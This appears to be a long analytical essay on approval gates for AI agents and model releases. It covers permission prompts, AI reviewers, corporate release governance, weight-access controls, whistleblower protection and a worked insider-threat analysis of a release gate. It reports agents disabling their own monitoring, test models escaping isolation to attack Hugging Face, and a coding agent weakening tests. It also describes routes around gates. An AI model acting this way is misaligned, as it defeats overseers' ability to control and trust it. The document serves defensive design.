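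The split between private files and the internet works the other way round. If the agent with the files can send only a fixed-length message to the agent with internet access, the second agent can leak no more than that message contains, however much it sends out. This limit assumes that the two agents have no other way to signal to each other, such as through the timing of their messages. L3M does not yet enforce the limit.

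An agent in L3M can never approve its own build script or widen its own grant, but the other separations of duties are optional. A person can remove the separation between private files and the internet by writing one grant that covers both. Barings similarly left Nick Leeson in charge of both trading and settlement.

Narrow permissions also make agents less successful at their tasks. On 37 programming tasks with three attempts each, agents with a general command line had a success rate of 41.7 per cent, compared with 27.0 per cent for agents limited to tools whose effects were reversible or limited in advance. Eisenach and colleagues had not tuned the system, so the gap may narrow with tuning.

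### When a person has to approve

Sending every action to a person for approval leads to rubber-stamping, according to AWS's agent-building guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. AWS would let agents read data without approval and keep the strictest approval for actions such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Fixed rules should decide which level of approval applies, because a language model that had read the same material as the agent could be persuaded by text hidden in it to label a dangerous request as harmless.

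Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. This rate does not show how carefully users review requests, because even a careful user would approve most of them if the agent seldom asked for anything harmful. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. Two users could each refuse 70 requests, giving the same 93 per cent approval rate, but one who read them all might stop all ten harmful ones, while one who refused at random would on average stop fewer than one.

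An organisation could test whether approvers are paying attention by occasionally inserting a fake request that any attentive person should refuse. The share of fake requests they refuse would measure their attention much better than their approval rate does.

Research on browser security warnings suggests that people pay more attention to some warnings than to others. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, cite such research when they warn that frequent confirmation requests train people to approve blindly. But one of the studies they cite, by Akhawe and Felt (2013), found that while people clicked through about 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, they clicked through only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing. Approvers may therefore stay alert if requests are rare, clear and usually about something that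 matters.

AWS warns that review becomes a formality when the approver sees only the proposed action, without its reasons, data sources or possible consequences. But most of that context comes from the agent requesting approval. An approver who reads only the agent's account has the same weakness as Kerviel's checkers, who relied on his explanations.

Standing approvals reduce the number of prompts by letting a person approve a type of action once, after which the agent can repeat it without another prompt. AWS would limit each approval to a specific command or resource, make it revocable, and either exclude the riskiest actions or require people to reconfirm them periodically. Standing approvals lack Jing's single-use protection, so they suit actions that do little harm if an agent repeats them at the wrong time.

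### When nobody answers

A request may arrive while the approver is asleep. Jing's system refuses a request that goes unanswered for a fixed time. AWS likewise advises that an unanswered request for a risky action should go to another reviewer or end in a safe fallback, "typically blocking the operation".

AWS treats changes to an agent differently from actions the agent takes. For changes, *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* accepts automatic approval of low-risk ones when the approver doesn't respond in time, and sends higher-risk ones to a backup approver. This is meant to limit delays, since AWS warns that people may bypass or drop a change that has waited for days.

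If silence counts as approval for low-risk changes, safety depends on who decides which changes are low-risk. AWS's examples include minor rewording of an agent's instructions and adjustments to logging, which it says can't materially alter the agent's behaviour. But a change to logging can affect whether anyone finds out about that behaviour, so an insider who wanted to override a veto quietly could start there. A company that uses this rule should exclude any change that affects logs, alerts or the approval rules.

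A backup approver creates a milder version of the same problem. If a request passes to someone else after an hour, its proposer can wait to submit it until the stricter approver is on holiday. The backup should at least see who received the request first and whether that person objected.

Eisenach and colleagues provide a little evidence on how blocking commands affects agents' work. L3M sends some disputed commands to a person, but in unattended sessions it has to approve or refuse them itself. Agents solved 43.2 per cent of the programming tasks when it refused every disputed command and 40.5 per cent when it approved them all. With only 37 tasks, this difference is not meaningful, but the results give no sign that refusal did harm. Disputes affected just 2.4 per cent of the commands under review, and the agents could often try another approach, whereas an agent that needs a particular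 payment approved before a deadline may have no alternative.

### When another model approves

L3M rarely refers commands to a person because a second model reviews risky ones first. The reviewer reads the command and the agent's reason for it, judges whether the command is safe, and sometimes suggests a safer method. The agent can accept the suggestion, withdraw the command or defend it. A person decides only if the agent and the reviewer still disagree after the defence. If the reviewer fails to give a verdict, L3M treats the command as unsafe.

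In the programming tests, the reviewer judged about two-thirds of commands safe at once. When it objected and the agent defended the command, the reviewer withdrew the objection about nine times in ten. The agent may have supplied facts the reviewer lacked, or the reviewer may have been too easy to persuade. The tests cannot show which, because they measured whether agents finished ordinary tasks, not whether the reviewer stopped deliberate attacks. Review increased the number of model calls by about 85 per cent and the amount of text processed by about 50 per cent, with no clear effect on task success.

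Eisenach and colleagues call this review an extra defence and rely on the limited grants as the main boundary. That seems right, because the agent and its reviewer can together get a command through without a person seeing it, and both were Anthropic models.

Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The best available reviewer may therefore have much the same blind spots as the agent.

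In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Neither study tested approvals for dangerous actions, but their findings are consistent with the results for GitHub's panels of AI code reviewers, which found far fewer bugs than independent reviewers would have.

Jing's figures suggest that a panel of poor approvers would add little protection. The three models guided only by an instruction let through 53, 56 and 59 of 59 disguised dangerous actions. If each action had needed approval from all three, the panel would have stopped at most 6 + 3 = 9 actions, and that only if the first two models never refused the same one. At least 50 would still have gone through. With error rates this high, the panel would fail whether or not the errors were correlated. These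 figures again count a model's request for approval as permission.

A second model is more useful for refusing actions than for approving them. It can stop an action that the fixed rules allow, or send it to a person, but its approval never overrides the rules. This delays some honest work, but an agent that persuades the second model gains nothing beyond what the rules already permit.

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents on routine jobs had weakened their own monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). According to Zorz's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the company already required an automated reviewer, Auto-Review, for all internal use of its coding tool Codex, and has updated it to detect and block attempts to disable the monitoring. OpenAI also plans to require a safety case, a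 documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of work, and to automatically shut down any work that falls short.

The planned shutdown is probably the more important change. OpenAI already expected Auto-Review to block attempts to get round security measures, and the update gives it more specific instructions for doing so. A system that stops any work that isn't adequately monitored would do so even when the reviewer misjudged a request. It would also interrupt legitimate work whenever the monitoring broke down, which gives staff a reason to maintain the monitoring but also to ask for exceptions.

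### When a refusal leaves the user worse off

A gate can harm the person it protects even when it is right to refuse. Bhatia and Neuman imagine a user who asks an agent to secure a rented flat. The agent pays a holding deposit, which the user will lose if the application isn't completed. The letting agency's own agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification, far more than the user had agreed to share. A security monitor stops the process, as its rules require. This protects the user's data, but the user loses both the deposit and the flat.

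A person in the same position could have argued with the agency or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy. The monitor made that choice for the user. Bhatia and Neuman argue that security engineers count such a refusal as a success because they measure the decision and not the outcome the user has to live with.

One proposal is to include a remedy, such as cancelling a pending charge, whenever an agent receives permission to do something with real consequences. The remedy would remain available after the task passed to another company's agent. For a loss that nobody can reverse, such as a lost deposit, the system would pause before aborting and give the user a short summary of the choice.

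This would let the person whose data is at stake openly override some refusals, and that person has a better claim to do so than the agent does. It would not suit a gate that protects other people, because a user who stands to lose a deposit has a strong reason to approve anything. The user may also be asleep when the question arrives, a problem that Bhatia and Neuman leave unsolved.

They also warn that if mistakes are easy to undo, developers might let agents guess more often. They propose recording every reversal against the agent that caused it, much as airlines record near misses. They haven't measured this effect, and the whole case rests on argument and one invented example. Jing's figure of 11.1 per cent confirms that a strict system refuses some legitimate work, but it doesn't measure how much each refusal would affect a user.

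The harm in the example arose partly because the AI agent paid before it knew which documents the letting agency would demand. If it had asked for the list first, the monitor could have objected while the user still had the money. Letting agencies may insist on payment first, but where an AI agent can choose, it should take the steps most likely to be refused before the irreversible ones.

### Two people for a biometric match

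Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a two-person rule for one use of AI, remote biometric identification, in which a system tries to identify people, usually at a distance, by comparing them with a database. If a stadium used such a system to look for banned fans, it could not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority had separately verified and confirmed it.

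The Act requires the two people confirming a match to be "natural persons", so a second AI model cannot replace either of them. It also requires them to check the match "separately". If the second person sees only that a colleague has already confirmed it, their approval adds little to the first check. Even two people who work separately may make the same mistake, because both start from the system's suggestion and probably look at the same two photographs. Checking other evidence, such as a ticket or an identity card, would make their judgements more independent.

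Because the article requires at least two confirmations, one refusal blocks action if only two people are on duty. But the article does not specify what happens after a refusal, so an impatient manager might ask a third person. The stadium's procedures would have to prevent this, for example by making the first refusal final or by showing it to anyone who reviews the match later.

The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone that recognises its owner's face. It also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the two-person requirement is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so this exception can remove the second check where a mistake would do the most harm.

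Article 14(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's "Digital Omnibus" changes to the Act postpone it, along with the other requirements for this class of high-risk system, to 2 December 2027.

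## Who can stop the release of an AI model

The gates around an AI agent control what it does once it is running. Before then, someone has to decide whether the model behind it is fit to use. At the leading AI companies, a few executives and directors usually make that decision.

An AI company needs to control who can release a model to the public and who can copy or change its weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that make up the model. A company usually releases a model by running it for customers on its own servers, so it can withdraw the model later. It cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights, and whoever has the copy can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. An insider who changes the weights after the safety tests may be harder to notice, because the company would release the changed model without testing it.

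### A test in India without clearance

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the process for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Microsoft describes it as a safety review, before first release, of models that cross capability thresholds the two companies defined together. They used it for several models, including GPT-4.

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, then unreleased, on Bing users in India without their knowledge. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, which found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the companies' joint board. In June 2024 Microsoft first told the New York Times that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model. It then confirmed that small tests had included results from an early version of GPT-4, and said that the joint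 board had approved them only afterwards.

Microsoft already had the model and owned Bing, so it had the technical means to release the model without deceiving the board or waiting for its answer. The board's review depended on Microsoft's staff choosing to wait.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apparently did not tell the company's directors about the test. Windows Central reports that he met with them without mentioning it, and that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the test was one of the red flags that led the directors to briefly dismiss Altman in November 2023. If these accounts are right, people at OpenAI knew that Microsoft had ignored their advice, but the directors, who oversaw the company, did not.

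### Did GPT-4 Turbo need a review?

A second dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in November 2023. It came up repeatedly in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a recorded deposition that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the Deployment Safety Board's review, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified that he had been dishonest about GPT-4 Turbo in particular. According to Sarkari Forms, she said Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's legal department considered a review unnecessary.

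Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and claimed that Altman had released the model without a safety review. When Molo put this to David Schizer, a governance expert, Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct. As The Mendocino Voice (2026) explains, Schizer was giving an opinion on a claim Molo still had to prove, so his answer is not evidence that Altman released the model without a review.

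Murati and McCauley had both fallen out with Altman, and Musk owns a competing AI business. But Murati supported Altman's return in 2023 because she feared the company would collapse, so hostility alone is a less convincing explanation of her testimony. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims about the company's turn towards profit. That verdict does not settle who was right about GPT-4 Turbo.

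Whichever account is true, the dispute exposes a weakness in the procedure. If the person who wants a release can also say that the review does not apply, the reviewers may never get a chance to refuse. A company could instead send every new model to the reviewers and let only them declare in writing that a model needs no review. That would add little work, since they could exempt a minor update in minutes.

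### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

A month after Altman's dismissal and return, OpenAI announced that an internal Safety Advisory Group would send its reports to the company's leadership and its board at the same time, so the directors would no longer have to rely on the chief executive to tell them about a risk. Leadership would decide on releases and the board could reverse the decision, ETV Bharat reported.

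The board's power became more formal in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by a nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change in return for commitments from OpenAI. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds. In decisions about safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

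The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its questions had held up other models many times, and that there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that opposed the restructuring, calls this encouraging but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. The testimony is still better evidence than a written rule, because it shows that the company has waited when asked.

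It is less clear what happens if the committee does nothing. Delaware's summary describes a power to halt a release, while Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) describes a right of approval. If the committee did not respond, a release could go ahead under a power to halt, but not under a right of approval. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the contract.

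The committee's independence depends heavily on Kolter. By September 2026 he was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. He attends the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the information its directors regularly get. But as chair he cannot halt a release alone, and the committee's other members all help run the company whose releases they may have to stop. If the committee had four members and decided by majority, Kolter would need the votes of two of the other three.

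The same overlap weakens the nonprofit's power to appoint and remove the company's directors, since most of the people who hold it would be judging themselves. OpenAI agreed that within a year of the restructuring it would have a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. Ten months later it had not named one. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had any staff of its own to help it examine a model.

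### Harm before the release

A refusal to release a model may come too late if the model can do harm during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped from their isolated environment. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and copied several of its private code repositories.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the tests. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and the company resumed the tests three days later, after a repair. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time, according to a letter from 20 members of Congress described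 in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

The committee oversees the development of models as well as their release, so it could presumably have demanded better monitoring. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier incidents. A lone employee who wanted to stop the evaluation apparently had to persuade the managers responsible for finishing it. A company could let any member of its safety staff pause a test for a day, as many laboratories let a biosafety officer stop unsafe work. Each false alarm would waste some computing time.

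### Two decision-makers at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision to two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. If both must agree, either can refuse. However, the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement, and the officer is an employee who can presumably be fired.

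Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of the decision only after it is made. The trustees hold no shares in the company (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust chooses its own new members and appoints some of the company's directors, so the trustees are harder for management to replace than the Responsible Scaling Officer. However, Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

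The board and the Trust each have a veto when Anthropic's case for going ahead, set out in a Risk Report, depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies already create. Both bodies must then explicitly approve the report. But the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and so probably decides whether a case depends heavily on that argument. As with GPT-4 Turbo, someone who takes part in the decision may also determine whether others get to review it.

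Timing can also weaken this veto. Risk Reports appear every three to six months rather than with each release. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the policy does not explicitly require the board or the Trust to approve that analysis.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with more conditional promises. For example, it will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors and lacks a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers pause, the least careful will set the pace. That could well be true, but an employee who wants to stop a release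 can no longer just point to a missing safeguard and must also win an argument about competitors.

Under the policy, at least 200 employees receive each Risk Report in full, and the public gets a redacted version. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance received the full report, but Anthropic decided that some of the material was too sensitive for a growing staff. The Trust can ask for an outside review and must approve the reviewers. The reviewers can publish their objections but cannot block a model. They have 30 days to comment, and the model may be in use by then.

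### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the February 2025 version, the company can put a model that reaches one of these levels on general release only after a corporate governance body judges its safety case for the model adequate. The framework gives three internal councils as examples. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses, which addresses part of the problem that OpenAI encountered in testing.

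A release needs the council's approval, so it cannot go ahead if the council does not respond. But the framework does not specify who sits on the councils, how they vote or who can replace their members, so outsiders cannot tell whether a council would refuse something that Google's senior management wanted.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company's leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal council |
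| Who can refuse | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee | Either of the two, if both must agree; in one situation also the board or the Trust | The council |
| Who can overrule a refusal | Not stated; presumably the nonprofit's board | Not stated; the board can change the policy after consulting the Trust | Not stated; presumably senior management |
| Who appoints and removes whoever can refuse | Presumably the nonprofit's board | Not stated for the officer; the Trust chooses its own members | Not stated |
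| Who is told | The committee's chair gets what the company's directors get | The board, the Trust, staff and, in part, the public | Governments, if a model poses a serious risk that safeguards do not contain |

All three companies wrote most of these rules themselves and can change them. The main exception is OpenAI's commitments to the state attorneys general, who can hold the company to them and must get advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

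### Two people to reach the weights

An insider with free access to the weights could ignore all these committees. An October 2024 entry in Anthropic's policy log (2026) sets out a plan to end standing access to them. An employee who needed the weights would have to give a reason, confirm the request on a hardware security device and get another employee's approval. Access would be temporary and limited to what the task required. A second person would also have to review production code, so that no one could write a program that fetched the weights without approval.

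In May 2025 Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that its more than 100 security controls now included two-party authorisation for access to model weights. As with code review, this protection is weaker if any colleague can give the second approval, because an insider then needs only one careless colleague or friend to approve.

The hardware device is especially useful against automated insiders. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to some of the company's own systems and read hundreds of stored credentials. An agent that steals two employees' passwords could make a request and approve it if approval required only a password, but it cannot touch a device on somebody's desk. It could still mislead the approver with a false reason for the request.

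Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its systems. Suppose that a model's weights take up one terabyte and that the limit is one megabyte per second. Copying them out would take

1,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 1,000,000 seconds,

or about eleven and a half days. This gives the security team time to notice a theft even if both approvers were dishonest.

### How much security is enough?

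Eight days before that announcement, Anthropic had narrowed the range of attackers its Level 3 security standard was meant to stop. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal the weights, and that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get it by tricking the released model into ignoring its safeguards. The first argument addresses how likely a theft is, not how much harm it would do. A single thief who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards, and nobody could undo that.

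Anthropic's levels are easy to confuse with the security levels in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which use similar numbers but define each level by the attackers it should keep out:

| RAND level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
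| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The same agencies' highest-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

RAND expects security at the third level and above to protect against insiders. At the fourth and fifth levels, an insider may also have a state's money and tools. Two-party authorisation is less effective against such an insider, who could bribe or threaten the second person or plant an employee of their own.

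Anthropic's current policy recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for any developer whose models could replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, or could automate AI research. For automated research, it adds that even insiders with the greatest access should gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe, and it names the chief executive and the most privileged engineers among them. Few rules for any dangerous technology go as far. The American president, for example, has sole authority over nuclear weapons.

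However, this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other companies do not. Its own plan relies more on detection. The company intends to keep records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. This could expose an insider who got past the two-party rule, provided that nobody being monitored can alter the records and the monitoring models do not watch only copies of themselves.

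### The dismissal of three researchers

Committees rely on staff to tell them when something is wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which raised the question of whether its staff can report problems safely. None of the three had a formal veto over releases. Korbak and Balesni had worked on investigating the Hugging Face incident, and Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, had helped lead its work on safety cases.

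OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose specific reasons (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

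The three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, and in separate posts:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. He says OpenAI told him that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, which was part of his job.
- Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
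- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models monitorable. He says that senior people supported this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

According to the letter from members of Congress, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at an outside safety group. This might support the company, and the setting would make it hard to establish what the three researchers had shared. But they deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and many people use disappearing messages routinely.

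The public evidence is not enough to determine whether OpenAI's dismissals were justified. The company may be unable to publish details without revealing the information it wants to protect, but unless it does, other employees cannot tell what conduct could get them dismissed. The three wrote that colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, the Safety and Security Committee may hear less about the next problem, even if every dismissal was fair.

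An independent body could examine such a case in confidence. For staff whose work informs release decisions, the company could suspend access to sensitive systems at once but make a dismissal final only after the Safety and Security Committee had seen the evidence and heard the employee. The suspension would stop a leak as quickly as a dismissal does, though the company would have to pay the employee for a few more weeks. This process would protect staff better if more of the committee's members were independent of the company.

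### What California's law protects

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of the largest AI developers from retaliation if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

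An employee who sues must first show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send the employee monthly updates on any investigation.

Outside evaluators such as METR are not among the recipients, so this law would probably not protect conversations like Korbak's, though other laws might. This law would also be hard to use when a reviewer has only a modest doubt about a test, which is often the case before an accident.

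The law requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish, and an employee may report a breach. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework OpenAI wrote to comply with the law, its Frontier Governance Framework, is narrower than its older Preparedness Framework. Only the older document commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability. An employee who reports that OpenAI has broken that promise may therefore have to show a catastrophic danger as well as the breach.

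Anthropic's policy also lets staff report breaches anonymously, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, it must go to a board member. The company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. These promises cover concerns that SB 53 might not, but employees have weaker means of enforcing them.

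### When the government refuses

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). An executive order in June had asked developers to let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order described this as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis concludes that it is a licensing system in practice. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

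Anthropic's management could not overrule this refusal or dismiss the people behind it. In that respect, the refusal was stronger than anything in the companies' own rules and resembled the CDC's power to stop research at the Army's laboratory. The refusal was also open, because customers could see that the models were no longer available.

The government is independent of the company, but it may still be a poor judge of safety. Congress did not design export controls to test whether a model is dangerous, and the officials who apply them answer to a president who may want to favour or punish a particular company. A law that set out the grounds for refusal, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal would make misuse harder. The model would need to stay offline until a court had ruled on any appeal.

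The order took effect after the release, so customers who had already built products on the two models lost access to the models for 19 days. Anthropic could withdraw them only because it had not published the weights. Otherwise, people around the world could have kept running their own copies.

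## A release gate for an AI model, worked through

AI companies have said publicly who decides on a release, but little about how their computers would enforce a refusal. The gate described here is invented, using controls from the earlier cases. In this example, a company runs its model for customers on its own servers, and a release program puts each new version into service. Six employees may sign releases: three safety reviewers, and three second reviewers from departments outside the product team, such as security and legal.

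The first version of the gate has six rules:

1. A developer files a request with fingerprints of the model file and its settings, such as its standing instructions and safety filters.
2. One safety reviewer and one second reviewer must sign, and both signatures must name the same fingerprints.
3. The release program checks the signatures before it puts the model into service.
4. Silence means no. A request that lacks a signature after seven days lapses.
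5. Every refusal goes into a log with copies in two departments, and no administrator can alter both.
6. Changing the release program or the list of reviewers takes the same two signatures as a release.

An AI reviewer also reads the test results and writes a summary for the signers. We can test the gate by supposing that one insider at a time is dishonest or badly mistaken while everyone else does their job.

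### The developer and the coding agent

If a safety reviewer refuses, the developer can ask the other two, because the release program never reads the log of refusals. The release program can fix this by drawing one reviewer from each list at random, keeping the request with that pair, and blocking it if either refuses. A random draw also makes it harder for two dishonest reviewers to arrange to be assigned the same request.

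The developer could instead train the refused model for a few more minutes, which changes its fingerprint, and submit it as new. A refusal should therefore apply to every model that descends from the same training run, and later requests should go back to the same two reviewers. The training system, rather than the developer, has to record which model came from which, because the developer has a reason to misreport it.

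A subtler trick is to have the settings file load the safety filters from somewhere else instead of containing them. The developer can then edit the filters after the reviewers have signed, and the fingerprints will still match. The servers should accept only a settings file that contains everything the model needs.

The developer could also call the release a test, as Microsoft did when it tried GPT-4 on Bing users in India. The gate therefore has to cover any use by people outside the company, whatever the developer calls it.

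The coding agent has the developer's permissions. Rule 6 stops it from rewriting the release program, but not the programs that test the model. An agent told to make a failing test pass might weaken the test, and the reviewers would then see good results. Rule 6 should also cover the tests, the log and the training records, though this will slow down researchers who improve the tests every week.

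The agent could also sign a release itself if a reviewer keeps a signing key on a laptop where the agent runs. Keys belong on separate devices that sign only when someone presses a button.

### The AI reviewer

The AI reviewer cannot sign, but both signers read its summary. If it overlooks a failed test, or text hidden in the test results misleads it, both may approve a dangerous model. At least one signer should get the results directly from the test system and rerun a sample of the tests on a separate computer. The AI reviewer can still list its concerns, which both signers must answer in writing. If it malfunctions, it can waste their time but cannot permit or prevent a release.

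The signers should also decide without seeing each other's verdicts. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two experiments in which people searched images for rare targets, a task modelled on reading mammograms. In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner inspecting after the other. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent significantly less time searching than the first inspectors did. When the marks were hidden, Cymek found no sign of reduced effort.

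In both experiments, pairs found more targets than people working alone, so a second signer is worth having even if they know the first verdict. Hiding that verdict may lead to more false alarms, because pairs who worked without seeing each other's marks also raised more of them than people working alone. For the gate, a false alarm means refusing a safe model.

### The release engineer and the identity administrator

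The release engineer runs the servers and can start a model by hand, without the release program. So the servers themselves should check each model before loading it, much as Google's servers do with ordinary programs.

Even then, the engineer could bring back a version that the reviewers approved in January and the company withdrew as dangerous in March, because its signatures are genuine. The Update Framework, an open specification for protecting software updates, deals with this by numbering its signed lists of files. A computer rejects any list with a lower number than the one it already has. The lists also expire, so an attacker cannot keep a computer relying on an old list indefinitely by withholding new ones.

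The company can keep a similar list of the models its servers may load. Removing a model from the list should require one reviewer's signature, and restoring it should require two. If the list expires before anyone signs a new one, the servers can keep running the models already in service but load no others, so a late signature would delay releases without cutting off customers.

The identity administrator manages staff accounts and security devices. Rule 6 protects the names on the list of reviewers but not the link between each name and a device. The administrator could report that two reviewers had lost their devices, register two new ones, and sign as both reviewers.

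To prevent this, the list should contain the reviewers' keys, so that replacing a key counts as changing the list. The Update Framework requires a new list to be signed by enough keys from both the old list and the new one. If the old list needs two signatures and the new one three, at least two keys from the old list and three from the new one must sign. An administrator who has only the new keys therefore cannot change the list. The framework counts each key once, but it cannot detect whether one person holds two of them, so the company has to check that itself.

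This rule can also lock out honest people. If all three safety reviewers lost their keys in a fire, nobody could approve new ones, and engineers would have to install a new list on the servers by hand. Installing it should require several people and leave obvious traces.

### The chief executive

The chief executive has no key but employs all six reviewers. If a reviewer refuses a release, the chief executive could dismiss them and press the others to approve a replacement. Both departments that hold copies of the log also answer to the chief executive, so rule 5 protects the log from an administrator but not from the chief executive.

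Three changes would help. A refusal would stay in force after the reviewer leaves. An outside firm would hold one copy of the log. Any change to the list within 90 days of a refusal would also need a signature from a director whom the chief executive cannot remove. That director would receive every refusal automatically, so the chief executive could not choose which ones the director sees.

A chief executive could still order engineers to rebuild the servers without the gate. This would involve many people, so the override would probably not stay secret, but the gate cannot make the director respond.

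| Way past a refusal | Insider best placed to try it | What stops it after the repairs | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass the gate | Release engineer | The servers load only listed models | Someone copies the model to other servers |
| Forge an approval | Identity administrator or coding agent | Listed keys on separate devices | A reviewer presses the button without checking |
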